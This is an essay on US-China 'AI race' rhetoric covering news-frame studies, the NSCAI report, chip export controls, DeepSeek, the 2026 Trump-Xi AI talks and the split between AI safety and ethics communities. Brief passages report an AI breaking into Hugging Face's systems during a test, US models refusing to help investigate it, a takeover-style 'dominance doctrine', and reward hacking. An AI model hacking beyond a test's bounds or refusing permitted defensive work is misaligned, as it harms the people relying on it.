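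"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" (2018) accepts that talk of a race reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers, and countries such as China had announced ambitious goals. The paper's argument depends on distinguishing the risks of talking about a race, of running one, and of somebody winning it.

Describing AI development as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Once people accept the description, slow work such as safety testing or public consultation looks like time given away to a rival. If a regulator asks for six months to examine a new model, for example, the company can reply that China won't wait. Describing another country as an opponent also makes conflict more likely, and it can start a real race, because a government that hears it is losing will probably speed up.

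An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, which is the mechanism in the 2013 model. It can also increase the risk of conflict between countries. If one company or government wins, it may hold enormous power, even if it acted carefully during the race.

The remedy depends on whether a race has already begun. If it hasn't, researchers and journalists might prevent one by changing how they talk about AI development. New vocabulary won't stop laboratories that are already racing, which would need agreements that each side could trust.

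Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed other ways to describe AI development. One was AI for global benefit, already the theme of a United Nations summit in June 2017, the month before China published its plan. Another was cooperation for safe AI. Their example, quoted in *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, was the driverless car. Carmakers would all benefit from pooling records of accidents and near-accidents in varied weather and traffic, particularly as testing a car's safety may cost much more than getting it to drive. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also cited psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal for a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva.

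Rival frames were available at the start and had support from the United Nations, Microsoft and DeepMind, which meets the first test of path dependence. But the example of car safety is least persuasive in defence, where people worried most about a race. Cooperation on car safety is attractive because companies gain little from each other's crashes, while a defence ministry does gain from a rival's failures.

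*Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* proposes using path dependence deliberately. Governments would reward cooperation among AI researchers now, through liability law or codes of conduct, so that it became a habit. Later researchers would learn the habit from their colleagues and might keep it after the rewards ended. The best objection came from a reader in the comments, who pointed out that researchers could cooperate while their governments continued a military arms race.

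Critics of the race frame also struggled to criticise it without spreading it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides for a 2019 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), ended with the questions "Alternatives to an 'arms race' framing?" and "How do we talk about an AGI race?" An earlier slide contained the words "Beliefs matter". If people come to believe that AGI is close and that there is room for only one winner, that belief may be enough to make them race.

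In the health care experiment, a reply on the first day cancelled the advantage of the first frame. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also replied quickly, but they mainly reached other researchers, because members of Congress don't read the proceedings of AI ethics conferences. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) examined 21 major sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that only about a third discussed military uses, dual-use technology or an arms race. Hagendorff thought that guidelines seldom affected what developers did, and that a race had been under way in practice for a long time. The competitive frame was attracting defence budgets, while the cooperative frames were backed by principles and summits.

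### Counting the race in the news

Two studies from CSET measured how often the news described AI as a competition. One of them, *Mainframes* (2020), covered more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. The number of articles using the competition frame kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of the articles using the frame did so to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to urge a change of policy or criticised the frame itself. The Americans most often associated with calls for policy change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

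In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) then searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They looked for the competition frame and three others: "killer robots" (autonomous weapons), "world without work" (machines replacing workers) and "economic gold rush" (the wealth that AI might create).

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
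|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames and appeared almost as often in 2020 as the other three combined. The killer robots frame had nearly matched it in 2015, when campaigners against such weapons were especially active. But only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent, used any of them. Most of the rest were company news or mentioned AI in passing.

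The increase in uses of the competition frame also largely reflects journalists writing much more about AI. The 2020 figures imply that roughly 56,000 of the AI articles, about 45 percent of the nine-year total, appeared that year. About 43 percent of the uses of the competition frame also came from 2020.

The search probably missed many uses. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles in which it had found no frame, and judged that six should have counted. The same rate across all of the roughly 122,000 articles without a detected frame would mean about 2,900 missed articles, nearly as many as the search found, though Imbrie and colleagues treated the result as reassuring. The sample is small, so the true number could be much lower or higher, and nobody knows whether the search missed some frames more than others.

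Imbrie and colleagues' count of articles using the competition frame included some that had nothing to do with China. An article qualified if a word such as "battle", "rivalry" or "competition" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so a story about two companies fighting over engineers could count. Google was the organisation mentioned most often in these articles. AI companies made up 36 percent of the organisations mentioned, compared with 17 percent for the US government and 1.4 percent for foreign governments. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that future researchers separate rivalry between states from competition between companies for talent. Without that separation, readers can't tell from the figures how often articles described a race with China.

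The press-release service PR Newswire supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame, more than any other source. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied 30 percent, which suggests that companies often described their own business as a competition. But the three services published about 43 percent of all the AI articles, so they used it less often than other sources did. Leaving them out would raise the share of articles using the frame from about 1.4 percent to 1.7 percent.

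Outlets also differed widely in how often they used each frame. *The New York Times* used the killer robots frame 121 times and the competition frame 105 times, while *Politico* used killer robots three times and competition 32 times. The database didn't include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*, so the *Journal*'s "The New Arms Race in AI" wasn't among the articles.

The competition frame's share of AI news peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan, which suggests that China did not start the talk of a race. An open letter of July 2015, in which thousands of researchers warned against starting "a global AI arms race" in autonomous weapons, probably contributed to the peak. A search for "AI" near "arms race" would count reports of that letter as uses of the competition frame, even though its signatories wanted to prevent a race. The killer robots search included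 "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so warnings about superintelligent machines could have raised that frame's peak too.

Imbrie and colleagues suggested that foreign policy specialists adopted the competition frame between 2012 and 2015 and that it then spread to general readers. Their data don't show this order, because the frame's share peaked in the same year in both studies. The counts fit a simpler account, in which writers were already describing AI as a contest among companies and armed forces, and China's plan made China the leading opponent.

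CSET's position complicates the charge that its network persuaded Washington to see AI development as a race. The centre employed people who later designed the restrictions on chip exports to China, but its 2020 study warned that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" and might discourage spending on safety.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, 13 months after China published its AI plan. It asked the commission to study how the United States could maintain a technological advantage in AI, along with subjects such as ethics and international cooperation. Because the commission was told to look for ways to keep a lead, it was likely from the start to report that the lead was in danger.

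Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and the other 14 members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They published their final report in March 2021. It runs to more than 700 pages, and the second of its two parts is called "Winning the Technology Competition". The commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. They recommended that the government should:

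- raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026
- spend about $35 billion on chip research and manufacturing, and stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips
- work with allies to keep the most advanced chip-making equipment out of China
- make the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025
- set up a White House council on technological competitiveness, led by the vice president
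- train more civil servants in digital skills and admit more highly skilled immigrants.

The commissioners opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that anyone could check whether Russia and China were complying. They also asked for talks with both countries about how AI might cause a military crisis to escalate, and wanted all three countries to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. As Page's argument about constraints would predict, the document had plenty of room for both competition and safety, although the two would later have to compete for money and officials' time.

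Both the facts and financial interests help to explain the report. China had made rapid progress, and its government did want to lead. Several commissioners also came from companies that sold computing services to the government and stood to gain from higher spending. The influence of earlier events shows most clearly in how Congress set up the inquiry. It had a staff and two and a half years to answer a defence committee's question, while no comparable body was asking how to organise a "CERN for AI".

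Executive agencies' strategies up to 2020 had mostly been about economic growth. The commission gave officials in the new Biden administration a detailed programme built around China, with draft legislation attached, which the earlier strategies had lacked. The commission closed in October 2021, and that month Schmidt launched a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with the commission's executive director in charge. He modelled it on a study of American strategy that Henry Kissinger had directed for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s, when the rival was the Soviet Union.

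## Why has the race frame survived opposite policies?

Joe Biden's officials cited the race with China as a reason to keep America's best AI chips from China, while Donald Trump's officials cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible, sometimes including chips to China. Companies and investors cited the race to oppose a California safety bill, and others cited it to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A frame normally includes a particular remedy, so it is odd that this one survived when the policies changed.

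### What counts as winning

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the first round a "decisive shift" because it targeted the computing power that the most advanced AI needs. The government first controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a rule of January 2025, so Transformer appears to be mistaken in reporting that the 2022 rules covered them. Trump's administration dropped the January 2025 rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

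Transformer's article grew out of *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues study how technology companies and investors have used the race with China. It describes a set of beliefs that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate everyone else for good. Anyone who believed all of this would see great value in delaying China by even a few months, and chips were the easiest thing to withhold.

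Several of Trump's advisers didn't believe AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, a Chinese laboratory that depends on American chips is better for the United States than one that has learned to do without them.

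| Who used the frame | What winning meant | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's officials | Building AGI before China | Keeping advanced chips from China |
| David Sacks | Having the world run on American technology | Exports of chips, software and standards |
| Nvidia | Sharing American technology with the world | Looser export controls |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Putting AI to military use first | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
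| OpenAI in 2025 | Prevailing over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party | Data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Opponents of California's SB 1047 | Keeping China from taking the lead | No compulsory safety tests |

Trump's own policy has also shifted, so the contrast between the two presidents is not a clean one. In 2025, his administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the company had to write off billions of dollars of inventory. A few months later the administration let sales resume, which angered national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, then tightened the rules again in November 2026. Officials could present each of these decisions as a way of staying ahead in the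 race.

The race frame has lasted partly because its remedy is to win, which doesn't point to any particular policy until someone defines winning. A new administration can therefore reverse its predecessor's policy and keep the same rhetoric.

The race frame's survival under opposite policies weakens the claim that early framing steered AI policy. If officials can use the frame to defend both selling chips to China and banning their sale, it can't explain which one they chose. At most, it explains the range of choices they considered, which is what Pierson meant by bounded change. People on both sides of the chip dispute argue about which policy would hurt China more, and neither side has to discuss what AI is doing to Americans.

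### Using China against regulation

In 2016, when Facebook was trying to enter the Chinese market, its head, Mark Zuckerberg, went jogging in Tiananmen Square. Two years later, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Opponents of SB 1047 used the same argument in 2024. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them in California. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". OpenAI mentioned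 China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's action plan and brought it into every request, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

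Warnings about losing the AI race have not reliably decided policy. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite warnings about China. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, but his main stated reason was that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky ways. The race frame also helped get a ban on state AI laws onto the agenda and into Trump's budget bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the ban in May 2025, as supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

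### Would deregulation help to win?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sets aside the question of whether there is a race and asks whether removing safety rules would help a country win one. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

1. A country that gets ahead will stay ahead for long enough to benefit.
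2. Safety rules slow development down substantially.
3. The extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

The case for deregulation depends on all three claims being true. If each independently has a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34 percent.

Abiri disputes the assumption of a lasting lead, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. These figures are good evidence that leads can shrink quickly. They are weaker evidence of how long leads last, because two systems whose scores differ by two percent could be a few weeks or a year apart. Someone who wants to abolish safety rules could quote the same figures to argue that America has no time to lose.

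According to an article in Lawfare, leads in AI shrink because the leader's discoveries leak. Unlike in an ordinary race, when the leader speeds up, its rivals get faster too. For example, Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

The reply to Abiri is that leads might stop shrinking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who expect this, a view it calls the "dominance doctrine". Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and the leader builds an AI that can do AI research ten times as fast as people can. Before the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made five years' worth of ordinary progress. It could then use its better AI to widen the gap, and eventually to develop weapons or cyberattacks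 that would disarm its opponents.

Nobody has yet seen one country's lead in AI become too large for others to close. Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which independent evaluators ranked third on a leading index, behind two American systems (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*). Anthropic's prediction could still come true, since it was about what happens after those models.

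Abiri's evidence on how regulation affects competitiveness is weaker. Much of the research concerns environmental rules, and one review of it found that they generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Abiri credits car standards with creating Tesla and BYD. But carmakers plan their models years ahead, whereas an AI company with a four-month lead would lose half of that lead if it had to wait two months for a safety test.

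China's own government seems to see a tradeoff between controlling AI and promoting growth. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe it as moving back and forth between the two since 2017, depending on how it sees China's economy and its technological position relative to other countries.

Abiri is most persuasive on security. In the near term, weaker rules make cyberattacks and automated disinformation easier. Later, they could let small groups get help with biological weapons and, in the long term, leave people with AGI they can't control. These risks don't depend on how far behind China is. If an American company releases a model that can help someone design a pathogen, Americans are in more danger even if every Chinese laboratory is ten years behind.

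### The DeepSeek loop

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently needed far less computing power. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment".

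Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries interpreted DeepSeek. They describe a loop in which people use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and others later cite these as proof that there is a race.

Their clearest example is the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed so it could still sell to China after the American government restricted chip sales. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s. A committee of the House of Representatives accused Nvidia of "skirting" the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. DeepSeek's success had become an argument for stricter controls. Xinhua, China's state news agency, instead said that the controls had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate on their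 own, which is an argument for China to build its own chips. If China does so, American officials will have a stronger Chinese chip industry to worry about.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* also describes American controls and Chinese responses as snowballing, and warns that a cornered China could look for leverage elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.

A loop like this could produce path dependence, but the chronology doesn't fit well. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, 15 months before R1 came out, so DeepSeek's success can't have been the reason for the ban. Officials may also have been right that chips were leaking, in which case stricter enforcement was a reasonable response to the leaks.

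Liu and Widder find a similar loop in beliefs about scale. Before R1, governments and investors widely believed that better AI requires ever more computing power. This belief led them to fund data centres, which then looked like evidence for it. R1 should have cast doubt on the belief, yet neither government gave it up, and American officials called for faster construction and more energy. The two governments may have been refusing to learn, but their conclusion may also have been sensible, because buying more chips can become a better investment if a new method gets twice as much out of each one.

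The public didn't always go along with either government. On Reddit, Americans discussing the chip focused mostly on Nvidia's share price. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek and pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. The loop seems to run mainly through the small group of people who make policy or write about it. Early frames were also most likely to have had a lasting psychological effect on this group.

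Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". This is too strong given the loop they describe, because belief in a race can start a real one.

### The case that the contest is real

The simplest explanation for the race frame's survival is that it is largely true. Biden's and Trump's advisers had different donors, backgrounds and beliefs about AGI, and both groups concluded that China was the main competitor. Haydu's alternative to path dependence, in which successive governments face a recurring problem, would predict that agreement.

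Chinese leaders also treat AI as a matter of national power. Xi Jinping called it a strategic technology in April 2025, and Xinhua celebrated R1 as having put China ahead of America. By the summer of 2026, Chinese models were close enough to American ones to substitute for them. Cain describes how an AI broke into the systems of the American company Hugging Face during a test that went wrong. The company asked the best American models to help investigate, but they refused because the work involved hacking, so it downloaded and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

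AI can also matter militarily without being AGI. A country with somewhat better AI for hacking or directing drones would have an advantage in a war, and its opponent would be foolish to ignore that. The United States and China also compete over more than AI. The 2017 US National Security Strategy named China as a strategic competitor, and Republicans and Democrats have both kept to that view. It would be strange for the two governments to compete over ships, trade and Taiwan but not over the technology they both consider most important.

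Even if China isn't trying to build AGI, it could start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously, and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure to beat it. A government can change its goals quickly, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. On this reasoning, waiting for proof of China's intentions would mean reacting too late. Aschenbrenner then founded an investment fund, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests in energy, chips and data centres, so he has a financial interest in the argument, though that doesn't show it is wrong.

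The case is weaker on what kind of contest it is. Competition for customers has no finish line and leaves room for several winners. Military competition can go on for decades without a war. Only the dominance doctrine describes a contest with a finish line, after which it is too late for everyone else. This is also the version that makes any delay for safety look reckless.

### What does China want?

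China doesn't appear to be in that race, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China. They report that most of the government's influential advisers don't expect AGI soon, and that its leaders haven't made AGI a national priority. China's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended that America start a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, but they found no sign of a Chinese one. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

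Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that China's leaders see AI as a tool for meeting their economic and social goals over the next five years. Transformer notes that the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and gave nobody a decisive strategic advantage. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress". Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings quoted by Transformer, names efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots as axes.

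Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A government with a secret programme wouldn't mention it in a public plan, although tens of thousands of chips and a power station would be hard to hide. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion the Chinese company Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI. This comparison leaves out Alibaba and other large Chinese companies, which can pay for AI out of their own profits.

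The chip controls also make it hard to judge China's intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A country that wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips would behave much like one that didn't want it. Chinese policy before October 2022 is better evidence because there were fewer restrictions then. Sheehan sees continuity with the government's thinking from about six years earlier.

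More recently, Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have described similar ambitions. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the phrase commits the government to little, but earlier plans gave AGI even less attention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) revisited the question in October 2026 and concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but warned that America could provoke the race it fears.

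Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), challenged the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage, but accepted that AI might at some point allow a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also accept that rivalry between the US and China is inevitable for now. Both sides of this dispute therefore think there is a contest, but they disagree about whether China is pursuing the outcome that American policymakers worry about most.

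### Slowing down while staying ahead

The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts the race narrative with one about the need to slow AI down worldwide, and describes their policy implications as "in direct conflict". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has tried to combine the two. In 2024, he proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. In November 2026, the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

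Both positions can follow from treating a lead as time that a country can use. A country that is two weeks ahead can't stop for a six-week safety test without falling behind, but one that is eight months ahead can. Chip controls lengthen the lead, and safety work uses some of it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried that people who believe in a race see safety testing as time given away to a rival. Amodei's approach gives them a reason to spend some of that time on safety, provided they can measure their lead.

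The US lead over China in AI is hard to measure. Evaluators learn how good a Chinese model is when its developer releases it, and laboratories in both countries may have better models they haven't released. A company that sells AI also has reasons to describe the lead as long when it wants to pause and as short when it wants government help.

In September 2026, Chinese experts said that both sides of the American argument over slowing AI development wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance, according to Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, took the comments from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, so they are close to an official line. Still, they point to a real problem, because if Americans slow down only while also denying China chips, Chinese officials have little reason to see the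 slowdown as an invitation to do the same.

### Accuracy, interest or an early start

Accuracy, self-interest and an early start could each explain the frame's survival, so the useful evidence is about who uses it and when.

Race talk rose after DeepSeek, as we would expect if people use the frame because it is accurate. There is less evidence that it falls when China turns out to be further behind than people thought. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and in the same interview said that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead. These statements don't contradict each other, since chips and models are different things. But if officials talk about a race both when China is close and when it is far behind, the facts aren't influencing them much. Experts in countries on neither side, such as Brazil or India,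 would make a useful comparison, because if they also describe a race to AGI, American politics probably isn't the reason.

Zuckerberg's shift between 2016 and 2018 suggests self-interest, and so does the disagreement over chips. Nvidia sells chips to China and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic sells models, competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls. Better evidence would come from companies arguing against their own interests, such as a chipmaker that supported a ban on its own sales.

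Nvidia's choice of words also points to the race frame's early advantage. The frame was costing Nvidia sales, so the company had good reason to deny that there was a race, but it argued instead that export controls were a bad way to win. Even a company that the frame harmed found it easier to redefine winning than to challenge the idea of a race. Newcomers do the same in the example of advocacy groups arriving in a capital, once one frame is far enough ahead. However, Nvidia's managers may simply believe that there is a race.

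Researchers could separate these effects better by sending legislators the same proposal with and without a sentence about China, as the Schiffs did with stories and expert information. Some of the proposals should have nothing to do with China, such as a rule on how hospitals buy AI software. If the sentence increased support for those too, legislators would be responding to a familiar argument and not to the facts about China. Meeting records would help test the role of interest, because they could show whether an office started to talk about the race before or after lobbyists visited.

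The evidence so far suggests that each explanation accounts for something different. Real competition explains why nearly everyone in Washington accepts that there is a contest. Speakers' interests explain much of what they say the contest requires. The frame's early start is the most plausible reason why people who want such different policies all describe them as ways to win, but this explanation has the least direct evidence.

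### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In September, the month of the Washington summit, Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold regular AI talks and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

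The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. A year earlier, officials around Trump had dismissed the idea that even AGI was close. The new name doesn't show that they had changed their minds, because Trump uses it for AI in general.

Bessent led the American preparations for the next meeting. In a speech on 10 November, he said that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had agreed to the warning channel in September but was reluctant to add other safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Earlier in the year, Bessent had written that the real threat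 to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The meeting itself was friendly, with some hand-holding and a brief hug, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two agreed to establish minimum safeguards and discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the same day, Trump told the wider gathering of leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called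 for the two countries to work together on security risks and keep the technology under human control.

The most specific result concerned military uses of AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be able to start major military operations by itself. This went further than a November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the National Security Commission on AI had asked for in 2021. The public account of the new agreement comes mainly from Bessent's television interview, and nobody has explained how either country would check the other's compliance.

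Race language hardly changed during these months. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Asked about the military agreement, he said it had "nothing to do with competition". Officials had added a second way of talking about China and kept it separate from the first. That was easy because the two had not yet conflicted. None of the commitments made public by early December would require either country to delay a model or give up a chip.

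## How did safety, ethics and existential risk become separate agendas?

In October 2016, Obama White House officials wrote that worries about superintelligent machines belonged to the long term and "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the sentence the same day and reported the officials' view that machines with general intelligence were decades away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to control such machines, had sent the White House its own submissions. It reprinted the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

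Researchers who worried about AI's present effects were received more warmly. That July, the White House and New York University held a symposium called AI Now, where 100 experts discussed inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, according to the AI Now Institute, which grew out of the event. The symposium's full title ended with "in the Near Term", according to the published version of a speech Obama's chief economist gave there, Furman (2016), *Is This Time Different?*.

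In the US government, the people studying present harms were the first movers. The government already officially sorted problems into "near-term" and "long-term", and the long-term ones did not yet require action.

### Two communities

"AI safety" and "AI ethics" became the names of two communities, although the word "safety" could easily have covered both. On the simplest definition, AI safety research is any research that aims to prevent harm from AI, including work to stop software from rejecting job applicants because of their race. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk.

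The safety community began with people such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal and be impossible to stop. Their standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They called the danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, turned the worry into engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing its job. Another was how to supervise a system whose work people can't easily check.

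Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the AI safety community recruits and keeps its members. A student might read Bostrom's book in a university club, get careers advice from an affiliated organisation, join an AI company and follow new safety research on the community's web forums. Prize competitions and donors sympathetic to effective altruism pay for some of the work. The FTX Future Fund was a large new source of money in 2022, and the community survived its closure when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working largely outside universities, these researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

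AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms and the social study of technology. Its best-known early finding was that facial recognition software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Two academic conferences founded in 2018 became its main venues: FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society. Its money came from other donors. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, after a dispute with Google, with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur.

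The communities also disagreed about what developers could do. As *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) points out, ethics researchers tend to think that developers can do something about social problems, which are very hard, while many alignment researchers doubt that developers can solve even the technical ones. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend.)

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords into safety (2,874), ethics (2,959) and both (609). By their count, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. They also found that 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two communities.

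These figures make the split look somewhat deeper than it is. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1 percent of authors still lay on 52.9 percent of the chains, so most of that result reflects how research networks are usually structured. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both lists. The study also doesn't compare this split with the separation between other neighbouring fields. Researchers in computer vision and in translation probably don't write many papers together either, but their fields aren't described as being in a schism.

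*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the subject matter of 3,550 papers. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appeared almost only in ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" almost only in safety papers. But both kinds of paper covered opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Safety papers have also grown more similar to ethics papers over time, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may partly be because more researchers now write with the same AI tools.

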